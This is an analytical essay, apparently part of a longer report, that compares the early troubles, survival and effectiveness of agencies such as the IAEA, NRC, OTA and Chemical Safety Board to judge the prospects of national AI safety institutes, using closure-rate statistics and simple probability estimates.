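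An agency can also get into trouble by doing its job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body in the Agriculture Department, angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it and gave its work to two other agencies. British ministers have often closed agencies their predecessors created, including some that met their targets, and the replacements did no better.

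A statute protects an agency partly because a president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Carpenter and Lewis find that agencies created by presidential order had the highest risk of being terminated, and that those created by a department's own order had about a third less risk. The American AI institute is in the second group because the Commerce Department set it up. But the estimates may overstate the effect of a statute, since an agency whose supporters were strong enough to pass a law would probably have been safer even without it.

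The institute has also faced some of the worst conditions in the table. In January 2025 a president from the other party took office, and his party held both houses of Congress. Party control did not reverse completely, because Republicans already controlled the House when Biden's administration founded the institute.

Carpenter and Lewis find that governments close fewer agencies when money is short, because closing an agency costs money at first. The government has to pay departing staff, compensate groups that relied on the agency and move any duties the law still requires. When Republicans tried to abolish the Energy Department in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would have to continue somewhere else. The link with deficits weakened when Carpenter and Lewis also accounted for how many new agencies the government was creating, so it is less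 certain than the effect of party control.

Reorganisation is a weaker warning sign than a hostile government. Among 142 independent US agencies, those that adapted on their own initiative were more likely to close, but staying the same did not clearly help either. The adaptation may not have caused the closures, since an agency already in danger has more reason to adapt. A change imposed by a minister may differ, because it can either replace closure or be a first step toward it. Deep budget cuts are easier to interpret because, as Carpenter and Lewis observe, they often come before a formal closure.

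### International organisations that die or stop working

International bodies also die more often than people tend to assume. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count of 561 international organisations founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39%, no longer exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them closed within a decade.

Governments formally dissolved about a quarter of the 218 organisations and let slightly fewer become inactive without closing them. Most of the rest merged with another organisation or were replaced by a successor, as the old air navigation commission was in 1947. Death rates were especially high in the 1930s and 1940s. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely than most to die, and those that did often had successors, because countries still needed common solutions to the same technical problems. Organisations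 with members worldwide also lasted longer than regional ones.

These results are encouraging for a body like the IAEA, which has a global membership and does mostly technical work. They apply less well to the IPCC, because the count leaves out bodies that other international organisations created. They do not apply to the AI institutes, because each belongs to one government.

Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 organisations to find out whether good design keeps an organisation alive. They recorded, among other things, how easily members could amend the founding treaty and how many people worked in the secretariat, the permanent staff. Only the size of the secretariat explained which organisations died. A large staff can look for new tasks, lobby governments and resist attempts at closure. Clauses that let a treaty adapt, on which diplomats spend a lot of effort, had no effect on survival.

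Powerful countries also give large staffs to the organisations they value most, so size may partly reflect their support. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and claim only that size and survival are correlated. *The Death of Major International Organizations* likewise finds that major organisations die at much lower rates than minor ones, and that only 21 major ones have died since 1815.

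*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members withdraw, but that they tend to survive the loss of a dominant regional power. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. The IPCC has lost its largest member but very few others, which gives some reason to expect it to last.

An organisation can also survive while achieving almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups. About 52% were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress toward their goals. About 10% were dead, with no meetings or visible activity. The other 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and met fairly regularly but made little progress, so a study that counted only formal closures would have missed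 most of the failures.

Zombie organisations often change their names in the hope of a fresh start. Gray found that economic cooperation in Central Asia went through five versions in about twenty years. Changing the mission can work better. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to promote trade, but it had little success. In 1990 it turned to security and sent troops into Liberia's civil war. Many observers now consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa.

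Gray attributes much of the difference between living and zombie organisations to their staff. An organisation needs to attract talented people, which is easier if its headquarters is somewhere they want to live, and to give them enough freedom to make policy. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests judging an organisation by comparing its current meetings and activities with its past ones. By that standard, the American AI center has declined in one respect, because it has stopped publishing assessments.

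### The National Biological Survey

Bruce Babbitt, President Clinton's interior secretary, created the National Biological Survey by departmental order in September 1993. It opened that November with well over a thousand scientists and other staff from the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and other parts of his department. Their job was to find out where the country's plants and animals lived and how they were faring. Babbitt hoped officials could then act before a species became so rare that the law forced them to stop a dam or a logging project.

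The survey could not regulate anyone, but landowners feared that its scientists would find an endangered species on their property and that other officials would then restrict how they used the land. In October 1993 the House passed a bill to establish the survey in law, with an amendment that required written permission before anyone surveyed private land. The Senate never passed it, so the survey depended on Babbitt's order and on funding that Congress had to renew every year.

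Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. In January 1995 Babbitt renamed the survey the National Biological Service, partly to reassure people who disliked the idea of a government survey of their land. Lewis recounts that the new majority wanted to close three of the department's scientific agencies, the biological service, the Bureau of Mines and the Geological Survey. Congress cut the biological service's budget and ordered it to merge with the Geological Survey. The merger took place on 1 October 1996, about six weeks before the service would have completed three years as a separate agency.

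Judged by survival, the agency had failed by late 1996, but most of its scientists kept their jobs and projects. They went on banding birds to track migration, running the annual count of breeding birds and working with universities to train wildlife researchers. This work is now part of the Geological Survey's ecosystems programme. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the programme's funding, but Congress kept it funded for fiscal 2026.

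The lack of a statute made the biological survey easier to absorb, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Bureau of Mines had a statute dating from 1910, and Congress still abolished the bureau and most of its functions. The biological survey's work probably survived because the Geological Survey was well suited to take it on and because other parts of the Interior Department needed the research. Before 1993, those parts of the department had employed many of the same scientists to do it.

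### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it wanted advice on science and technology that did not come from the executive branch. The office opened in early 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it and chose its studies.

The board caused much of the early trouble. Its members placed their own people on the staff and asked for studies that suited their interests. Some Republicans accused the first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, of trying to control the office. The first director, the former Democratic congressman Emilio Daddario, resigned in 1977, three years after the office opened. His successor, a former Republican governor of Delaware, left after little more than a year. An observer might reasonably have predicted that the office would remain a source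 of jobs and favours for its board, or that Congress would soon close it.

The third director, the physicist John Gibbons, took over in 1979 and stayed for more than thirteen years. He made the staff more independent of individual board members and concentrated on fewer, larger studies. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to many reviewers, and set out several policies for Congress to choose from without recommending one. Members of both parties could use such a report without accepting someone else's conclusion.

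The OTA could still be blunt about technical questions. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect space-based defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. Defence officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but the OTA asked outside experts to review it and stood by it. Fifteen years after it was set up, the OTA had a strong reputation and more requests for studies than it could accept.

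After the 1994 election, the new Republican majority wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending first. The OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the legislative branch's budget. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Others complained that a study could take two years, by which time Congress might already have voted. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an effort to save it, but the office closed at the end of September 1995.

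The office's statute did not protect it. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the law, which is still in force. Few voters would notice the office's absence, since its readers were mostly legislators and their staff, and the people who valued it most had just lost their majority.

Universities and other groups have preserved its reports, about 750 in all. Several European parliaments, including Britain's, had set up similar offices by 1990, and these outlived the original. In 2002, Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to try technology assessments. It now has a permanent team that does them alongside other duties.

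A forecast of failure made in year three would have been wrong for nearly two decades. The weaknesses visible in 1977 were bad management and meddling by members of Congress, and Gibbons largely fixed both. The office closed because it depended on one yearly vote. That dependence had existed from the start but seemed harmless while friendly majorities controlled Congress.

### The Chemical Safety Board

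The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board has had more internal trouble than either of those agencies, and it has outlived both. Congress authorised it in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. Legislators modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board. The new board's five members would investigate chemical accidents, publish the causes and recommend changes, but could not make rules or fine anyone.

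The board hardly existed for seven years. The Clinton administration tried to save the money, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department's safety inspectors could do the work. Congress funded the board for fiscal 1998, and it opened in January 1998.

Its third year can therefore be counted from the law or from its opening, and an observer at either point would have had good reason to expect failure. In November 1993, three years after the law, it had no budget to operate. In January 2001, three years after it opened, it had completed only a few investigations. Its first chairman, Paul Hill, had stepped down as chairman a year earlier after quarrelling with other members over who controlled staff and spending. The law had not clearly divided power between the chair and the rest of the board.

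The board did its best-known work after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180 in March 2005. Its investigators looked beyond the workers' mistakes to the company's years of cost cutting, worn equipment and poor supervision. They also noticed that BP had been judging safety by its rate of minor injuries, which gives little warning of an explosion. At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel that examined safety at all five of its American refineries.

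The quarrels over the chair's powers came back. In 2015 the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned under pressure from members of Congress in both parties, who accused him of mismanagement and mistreating staff who complained. For much of 2020 and 2021 the board had only one member, Katherine Lemos, who resigned as chair in 2022 after a dispute with two new colleagues. Unfinished investigations piled up. Congress had ordered the board in 1990 to issue a rule requiring companies to report serious chemical releases, but the board did not issue it until 2020, after a court intervened.

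This flaw dated from the board's founding and lasted, as one would expect from Stinchcombe's and Zegart's arguments, but the board still did good work between crises. Under its next chair, Steve Owens, the board finished its overdue investigations by the end of 2023. Engineers around the world train plant workers with its videos, which reconstruct accidents step by step.

Its survival is still insecure. During his first term, President Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing the board in his budgets, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 his administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing, much as the Clinton administration had in the 1990s, that it duplicated the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department's inspectors. Congress again rejected the plan and funded the board for fiscal 2026. The board's budget is about $14 million a year, and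 Congress could eliminate it without repealing the board's statute, as it did with the OTA.

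## Did early turbulence or a changed mandate predict later effectiveness?

The IAEA, the NRC, the aviation regulators and the IPCC all had serious trouble in their first fifteen years, and so did the biological survey, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the Chemical Safety Board. Because every agency had early trouble, we can't use its presence to predict which ones later did well. The age at which trouble came and the kind of trouble might still predict this.

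### Seven agencies side by side

In the table below, leadership losses, reorganisations, mandate shifts and focusing events count only if they happened before an agency turned fifteen or closed. A leadership loss means a head left early or members voted the head out. A reorganisation is a change of name, parent department or internal structure. A focusing event is an accident or scandal that changed the agency. The Chemical Safety Board's age runs from its opening in 1998. The American aviation regulators count as one body because their staff and duties carried over. The last three rows cover each body's whole record. A question mark means a reasonable person could code the entry differently.

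| | IAEA (1957) | NRC (1975) | US aviation (1926) | IPCC (1988) | Biological survey (1993) | OTA (1974) | Chemical Safety Board (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership loss | No (?) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reorganisation | No | Minor, 1980 | 1934, 1938, 1940 | Internal, 1992 | New name 1995, merger 1996 | Internal, from 1979 (?) | No |
| Mandate shift | Much wider inspections, 1970 | Only at its founding (?) | Control of fares and routes, 1938 | Loss of treaty work, 1990 | No | No (?) | No |
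| Legal basis | Treaty | Statute | Statute | UN resolutions | Departmental order | Statute | Statute |
| Focusing event | Cuban missile crisis (?) | Three Mile Island | Crash that killed Senator Cutting | Chapter 8 dispute (?) | None | None | None (?) |
| State at three | Weak | Secure | Growing fast | Respected, but without its main task | Already merged | Politicised, director gone | Few investigations, chairman gone |
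| Survival | Yes | Yes | Yes, in new forms (?) | Yes, short of money | No | No, closed at 21 | Yes, but insecure |
| Performance of its function | Mixed | Uneven, better after 1979 | Good, with serious lapses | Good | Work continued elsewhere | Good from about 1979 | Uneven |
| Effect on the outcome | Probably helped | Probably helped | Probably helped | Aided agreements, but emissions rose | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

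The doubtful entries that matter most are the IAEA, the NRC and the OTA. The IAEA's first director general served out his term and nobody reorganised the agency, so it counts as turbulent only because of public crises such as the Soviet boycott of his successor. Whether the NRC's mandate changed depends on whether we treat it as a new agency in 1975 or as the old regulatory staff under new commissioners. The OTA did its job well for about fifteen years and then closed, so its rating depends on whether we judge effectiveness by an agency's work or by its survival.

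### Six forecasts from year three

The year-three test can't include the biological survey, because it merged with the Geological Survey six weeks before its third anniversary and no separate agency remained to make a forecast about. For the other six agencies, the table compares what a sensible observer would have expected at year three with what had happened by year fifteen.

| Agency | Forecast at three | State at fifteen | Forecast of survival | Forecast of performance |
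|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A small aid body that few countries let inspect them | Inspector for a worldwide treaty | Right | Wrong |
| NRC | A competent regulator that argues about delays | Stricter and better informed, after an accident exposed poor management | Right | Wrong (?) |
| US aviation | Steady growth inside the Commerce Department | Much larger, after leaving the department and returning | Right (?) | Right |
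| IPCC | A slow fade once governments had a treaty | Author of an influential third assessment | Wrong | Wrong |
| OTA | A source of favours for its board, or early closure | Strong reputation and too many requests | Wrong (?) | Wrong |
| Chemical Safety Board | Failure | Open, with some excellent reports and unsettled management | Wrong | Half right (?) |

Three of the six forecasts of survival were right, but only one forecast of performance was clearly right. Both forecasts were right only for aviation, and even there the observer would have failed to predict nine years of argument about where the regulator belonged. Someone who ignored the agencies' condition at age three and predicted that each would survive to age fifteen would have been right all six times. But most of these agencies are well known partly because they lasted, so that record is less impressive than it sounds.

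Hindsight may have made these observers gloomier than people were at the time, but for the IAEA we have a contemporary forecast. TIME's *Lost Momentum*, published as the agency's board met to plan its 1960 programme, described it as an atomic information centre "lacking much to safeguard". Fischer later said almost the same, adding that nuclear material was so plentiful by 1957 that the agency would have found few customers even with a stockpile.

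In both accounts, the IAEA was weak at three years old because there was little demand for its inspections, not because it was bad at its job. Demand can change much faster than competence, so the agency's early weakness was a poor guide to its later effectiveness.

Aviation's early promise was less misleading. An optimist in 1929 would have been badly wrong about the budget but right about the licences, airways and inspections. The NRC is a better example of false promise, because nobody could have told from its legal powers and experienced staff that it was failing to learn from near-accidents.

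### What so few cases can prove

All four of the main agencies survived early turbulence. Suppose the true survival rate for turbulent agencies like them was p. If their fates were independent, the chance that all four survived would be p⁴. A 95% confidence interval leaves out rates that would make the result too surprising, with a limit of 2.5% at each end. The lowest rate that stays in is therefore the one at which four survivors out of four would happen 2.5% of the time:

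p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40

Four survivors out of four is consistent with any true survival rate from about 40% to 100%.

The four agencies may not even have been less likely to close than average. The closure rate that Carpenter and Lewis found for American agencies implies about a 64% chance of surviving from age three to fifteen, and four such agencies would all survive about 17% of the time. The interval is also too narrow, because the four aren't a random sample.

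Adding failures lets us check whether turbulence is more common among agencies that fail. We can measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of a sign among successes divided by its frequency among failures. We count the four main agencies as successes and the OTA and the biological survey as failures, and leave out the Chemical Safety Board for now. All four successes and both failures were turbulent. Six cases are far too few to conclude that no agency ever has a calm start, so we use the usual correction, called an add-one estimate, which adds one imaginary turbulent agency and one imaginary calm agency to each group.

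turbulence among successes = (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6

turbulence among failures = (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4

likelihood ratio = (5/6) / (3/4) ≈ 1.11

An observer who starts with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of 1.11 / 2.11, or about 53%.

On these numbers, turbulence is a very slightly favorable sign, but only because of the repair. Before it, the rate was 100% in both groups and the ratio was 1. Adding the imaginary calm agency lowers the rate more in a group of two than in a group of four. The calculation illustrates how little six cases can move an estimate, and the 53% is not suitable as a forecast. That figure also changes with how the cases are coded.

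| Coding | Turbulent successes | Turbulent failures | Likelihood ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1.11 | 53% |
| Chemical Safety Board added as a success | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Chemical Safety Board added as a failure | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.04 | 51% |
| OTA counted as a success | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 1.29 | 56% |
| IAEA counted as calm | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.89 | 47% |
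| Only trouble visible at three | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 40% |

The fairest version counts only trouble visible by age three, because it compares agencies at the same age. The IAEA and the IPCC were in difficulty by then, while the NRC and the aviation branch looked healthy. Both agencies that failed were also in difficulty, so in this version early trouble counts against an agency, as common sense would suggest.

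That result is still weak. Four of the six agencies were in trouble at age three, and if trouble had nothing to do with failure, there would be a two in five chance (4/6 × 3/5) that both failures were among those four. One of the two failures was the biological survey, whose trouble at age three was the closure itself. Without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, which lowers an even chance of later effectiveness to 43%. These cases slightly support pessimism about a three-year-old agency in difficulty, but they could not justify a large change of mind in either direction.

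### Does the kind of change matter more?

Counting early troubles gives renaming an agency the same weight as removing one of its powers. Four kinds of change to mandate or authority in these histories seem more likely to affect an agency's work, though each has counterexamples.

**Separating promotion from safety.** An agency that wants an industry to grow has a reason to overlook its dangers. Neuneck (2017) says the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear energy and prevent its military use was contradictory from the start. Yet the agency has kept both duties and become the world's nuclear inspector. Flying also became much safer in the 1930s under a regulator that was supposed to promote it.

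Separating regulation from promotion has also had disappointing results. Congress took promotion away from the reactor regulators in 1974, but the inquiry into Three Mile Island found that senior staff still had the old promotional outlook nearly five years later. The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation in 1996 but later approved the 737 MAX. A new statute can still remove some conflicts of interest, since the NRC, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, had no reactor programme of its own to protect.

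Narrowing an agency's task seems to have helped in two cases. The IPCC probably gained credibility when it lost responsibility for the treaty talks, and the OTA improved when its third director chose fewer and larger studies. But landowners feared the biological survey even though it had a narrow scientific job and no power over anyone.

A stronger counterexample comes from outside the seven. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) compares two United Nations food bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme. Western food exporters blocked the FAO's plans for a world food reserve because they feared lower prices. Over time, governments confined the FAO largely to collecting data, giving advice and writing voluntary codes, which threatened nobody's interests. The FAO came fifth from the bottom in ratings of fifty organisations by the British and Australian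 governments.

Like the FAO, the IPCC was left with collecting and summarising information, so the size of the task can't explain the difference, but control over it might. Scientists still wrote the IPCC's chapters and could reject wording that the evidence did not support, whereas committees of government delegates proposed most of the FAO's programme. A narrower mandate seems to help when the staff keep control of the remaining work.

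Among changes of mandate, adding powers after an accident has the best record. Three Mile Island led the NRC to create an office to study operating data. Midair collisions led Congress to put military and civilian flights under one agency. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to inspections beyond the places a government had declared. Each event exposed a particular gap, and the reform was designed to fill it.

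The reforms were often slow or short-lived. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, and the independent Air Safety Board that Congress created after Senator Cutting's death lasted 22 months. The NRC missed the hole at Davis-Besse despite its new powers. The examples are also biased, since people remember the accidents that led to reform better than those that changed nothing.

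An agency can lose its independence, its ability to publish, or both. In 1940 President Roosevelt put aviation rule-making and accident investigation under one board inside the Commerce Department. This loss of formal independence did not visibly damage the work, and the airline death rate still fell by about two thirds over the next decade.

In 2026 the White House ordered the American AI center to stop publishing its main findings. No government gave any of the seven agencies such an order, so their histories don't really show how losing the ability to publish affects later effectiveness. Defence officials wanted the OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, but the OTA refused. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which withheld the results of its emergency-cooling tests. Congress later broke up the commission, partly for other reasons.

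Publishing can also endanger an agency, as it did the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. An agency that keeps quiet may therefore last longer but become less useful to everyone outside government, so survival would be a poor measure of whether its silence did harm.

### Do agencies decay with age?

According to the best-known theory of how regulators develop, trouble should come late. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein divided a commission's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public demand for reform creates a commission, which begins with some energy. The public then loses interest, and the commission grows passive and comes to share the outlook of the companies it regulates.

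Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that Bernstein's comparison of an agency to a human life is misleading. People grow old without anyone attacking them, whereas Bernstein was describing capture, in which regulated firms subvert the agency. If Posner is right, an agency's age matters only because it gives firms more time to try to capture it.

Bernstein had little systematic research to draw on, and in 1961 he was still complaining that regulatory policy-making had "scarcely been studied" (quoted in Sabatier, 1977, *Regulatory Policy-Making*). His theory did poorly when researchers tested it. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) followed eight regulatory agencies over their entire lives and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, become more rigid or fall further under industry's control as they aged.

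Weingast (1978) offered an alternative to the life-cycle theory based on elections. While many voters care about an issue, politicians gain by making the agency serve them. When voters lose interest, producers dominate. A captured agency may recover if the public starts to care again. Weingast tested the two theories by looking at how Congress funded agencies, and the results tentatively favoured the electoral one.

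The NRC's history fits Weingast better than Bernstein. Three Mile Island frightened voters, and the agency became stricter four years after it was founded. By the 1990s public attention had faded, utilities were complaining about inspectors, and a senator won lighter regulation by threatening to cut the agency's budget. Bernstein's theory does better with the FAA's slowness over ValuJet, which came seventy years after the first aviation law. But the Atomic Energy Commission was already accommodating the builders of Fermi 1 within two years of gaining the power to license private reactors, too early for the agency's aging to be the cause. The IAEA and the IPCC, which don't regulate companies and so fall outside the theory's original scope, both became more capable after a weak start.

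### Reputation with whom?

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) defines an agency's reputation as beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences at once. This definition is more useful than a measure of popularity. A good reputation gives an agency some freedom, because a politician who interferes with a trusted agency suffers politically. It also weakens democratic oversight, because politicians have less reason to check the work of a widely admired agency.

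The OTA and the biological survey both lost the support of people they needed. Experts still respected the OTA, but it did not have the votes of the new majority in Congress. The biological survey's opponents distrusted its intentions, not its scientists' competence, and renaming it a "service" did not show landowners what officials would do with the data.

Reputation explains the IAEA's early years less well. The Soviet Union came to support inspections before the inspectors had done much to earn its trust. Reputation may matter more once an agency has done work that others can judge. If a testing body publishes nothing, only the officials who see its results can judge its competence, and those officials may also have the power to replace its director.

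### Freedom on paper and freedom in practice

The strongest statistical evidence on what makes an agency perform well comes from Lall's study of 53 international organisations. He measured how much freedom each organisation had in practice by combining its head's answers to a set of questions with the share of its money that came from sources other than governments. The questions covered whether staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and how members made decisions. He then scored the same features from the organisation's written rules.

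The two scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.35 where 1 would be a perfect match, and this could be due to chance. The FAO's constitution provides for majority votes on most matters and makes the director-general responsible for proposing what the organisation should do. In practice, governments decide almost everything by consensus, and their delegates draw up the main proposals.

Lall compared both scores with five governments' published ratings of how well organisations achieved their goals, used money and responded to the people they served. Organisations with more freedom in practice had better ratings in all six of his main comparisons, and in five of them a link that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Freedom on paper had no clear effect in any of the six. An organisation's age had no consistent effect either, which is another problem for theories of decay.

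Lall's explanation is that governments agree on a common purpose when they create an organisation, then use it for their own interests once circumstances change. This reverses an older worry that international officials with too much freedom will pursue bigger budgets and their own projects. Lall answers that officials who want money and influence usually have to show good results to get them. The World Food Programme, which had much more freedom in practice than the FAO, sent food to Soviet allies during the Cold War even though the United States, its largest donor, opposed it.

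Causation could also run the other way, because governments may give successful organisations more freedom. Lall tried to address this by using the technical difficulty of an organisation's work as an instrumental variable for its freedom. Difficult work protects staff's freedom because delegates can't easily draft an alternative or see whom a proposal would hurt. The method is valid only if technical difficulty affects performance through freedom alone, which Lall acknowledges he cannot verify. Technical work might also attract better staff, for example. More than three quarters of the organisations worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, so the findings may not apply to nuclear inspectors.

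A large permanent staff may help an organisation survive without improving its performance. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with such a staff were more likely to survive. But Lall found no clear effect of staff size on performance in his main comparisons, once he accounted for how much freedom organisations had in practice.

The IAEA fits Lall's argument only in part. Its first director general had little freedom in practice, and the agency achieved little. But Lall would treat the interests of the two most powerful governments as the main obstacle, and those interests gave the inspectors their work in the 1960s. The IPCC doesn't fit neatly either. Every member can veto its summaries and governments pay for most of its work, both of which would lower its score, yet it has done its job well. The technical difficulty that Lall describes probably protects it, since a delegate can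 dispute a sentence but can't easily write a chapter.

Lall points out that courts can usually enforce a national agency's statute, whereas no court can force governments to follow an international organisation's rules. That may be why a statute roughly halved the risk of closure in Lewis's data even though formal freedom made no clear difference in Lall's. A statute's protection is still limited, since no court would have made Congress fund the OTA.

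Lall also found that organisations had more freedom when they had close partners outside government, such as charities, businesses and other international bodies. Partners can lobby for an organisation, publicise interference and provide money. Lall's later book again puts these alliances at the centre of his explanation, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*. But the partners have to share the organisation's goals, and a regulator's most obvious partners are the companies that Bernstein expected to capture it. The NRC's partnership with the utilities' own inspection institute worked partly because the NRC could still shut a plant whose managers ignored the institute's advice.

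## Are the old agencies a fair comparison for the AI institutes?

Neither AI institute can shut anything down. Both lack a statute, depend on a few companies and test a technology that changes from month to month. Some of these differences make failure more likely than the older agencies' records suggest, but one makes it less likely.

### Two national agencies and two international ones

The NRC and the aviation regulators each belonged to one government, as the AI institutes do, while the IAEA and the IPCC belong to many. This difference matters most for survival, because one government can close a national agency, whereas the IPCC has so far continued without its largest member. Of the 561 international organisations in the count that Debre and Dijkstra cite, only about 9% died within ten years of their founding (39% died at some point, and 22% of those did so in their first ten years).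 At the 3.6% yearly closure rate that Carpenter and Lewis found for American agencies, about 31% would close in ten years.

The national agencies are therefore the better guide to whether an institute will last, but the work of the international pair, the IAEA and the IPCC, is closer to what the institutes do. The NRC could refuse a licence on the day it opened, whereas the IAEA could inspect only where a government had agreed, and the IPCC has no power to compel anyone. The British institute in 2026, like the IAEA in 1960, needed the US government's cooperation to get access to much of what it wanted to examine.

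### Which way does each difference point?

The missing statute lowers an institute's chance of survival. Lewis found that agencies created by statute had about half the yearly risk of closing. If we assume, for illustration, that half of all American agencies were created by statute, the average yearly risk of 3.6% splits into 2.4% for those agencies and 4.8% for the rest.

chance of lasting from three to fifteen with a statute = (1 − 0.024)¹² ≈ 0.75

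chance without a statute = (1 − 0.048)¹² ≈ 0.55

That is a difference of about 20 points. The estimate of how well an institute will work should fall by much less, because Lall found no clear link between formal independence and performance.

The institutes' lack of power to license, inspect or compel has an uncertain effect on their survival. Companies have less reason to fear a body without powers, but landowners feared the biological survey even though it had none. The lack of powers more clearly limits the institutes' work. The IPCC can work without powers because it reads published research, while an institute needs access to models that nobody outside the company has used. A committee of British MPs listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls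 for an AI Safety and Security*. The lack of powers should lower the estimate of an institute's performance, and lower the estimate of its effect on outcomes further, since someone else has to act on a bad test result.

Small size is a weaker reason for pessimism. The Aeronautics Branch started with $550,000, roughly $10 million in today's money and close to what the American center receives. But the branch had ten times as much by its third year, and the center's regular budget has not grown. Lewis found no clear effect of size on survival, so the lack of growth is more worrying than the amount, mainly because it suggests the center has no strong patron.

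An institute's results are less predictable because it depends on a few developers. It needs only a few agreements to see most of the leading models, but if one of three leading developers refuses, it loses access to about a third of them. If one of a hundred reactor owners had turned inspectors away, the NRC would have lost access to about 1% of what it oversaw, and it could have shut the plant. AI companies can also turn to private evaluators, whose access they can limit. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if companies turn to private evaluators.

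The AI institutes also have a harder job because the technology they test changes quickly. An aircraft maker can build planes to a certified design for years, and a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every inspection, but AI testers have to keep rebuilding their methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers now need to look at every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the correct result.

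But the same rapid change also creates demand for the institutes' work. The IAEA was weak three years after its founding because few countries wanted its inspections. By August 2026, even OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the American center more money and support, and by November the British prime minister was relying on his institute's advice. This greater demand should raise the estimate, at least for an institute whose government lets it meet that demand.

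### How long does reform take after a crisis?

The IAEA took thirteen years to become the inspector for a worldwide treaty. A sceptic can object that AI changes in months, so an institute could mature as quickly as the IAEA did and still be too late. The usual reply is that agencies don't mature at a steady pace, and that a crisis can speed up their development.

The table gives the time from four crises to the legal reforms that followed. The last column is an estimate of how often AI models would pass a test by the time of the reform if they passed it half the time when the crisis happened.

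| Crisis | Legal reform | Interval | Estimated pass rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that killed Senator Cutting, May 1935 | Civil Aeronautics Act, June 1938 | 38 months | 97% |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months | 92% |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Carter's reorganisation plan, in effect from October 1980 | 18 months | 85% |
| Discoveries in Iraq, mid-1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 70 months | Over 99% |

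The average interval is 38 months. The pass rates come from the British institute's finding that models could complete under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In odds, that is a rise from about 1 to 10 to 1 to 1, or tenfold in roughly two years. If the odds keep rising at that rate, they grow over 38 months by this factor:

10^(38/24) ≈ 38

Odds of 38 to 1 correspond to a pass rate of about 97%. Testers can no longer use a test that easy to learn much about which models are more dangerous.

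This calculation extends one trend on one kind of task, and progress on harder tasks may be slower. But other signs also suggest fast change. OpenAI and Anthropic released five models between them in about three weeks of September 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, although some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks.

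The four intervals probably make reform look faster than it is. All four crises led to reform, so the average excludes crises that led to none. Each interval also starts at the crisis, so it leaves out any earlier delay. Röhrlich points out that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, even though the war had ended with two atomic bombings.

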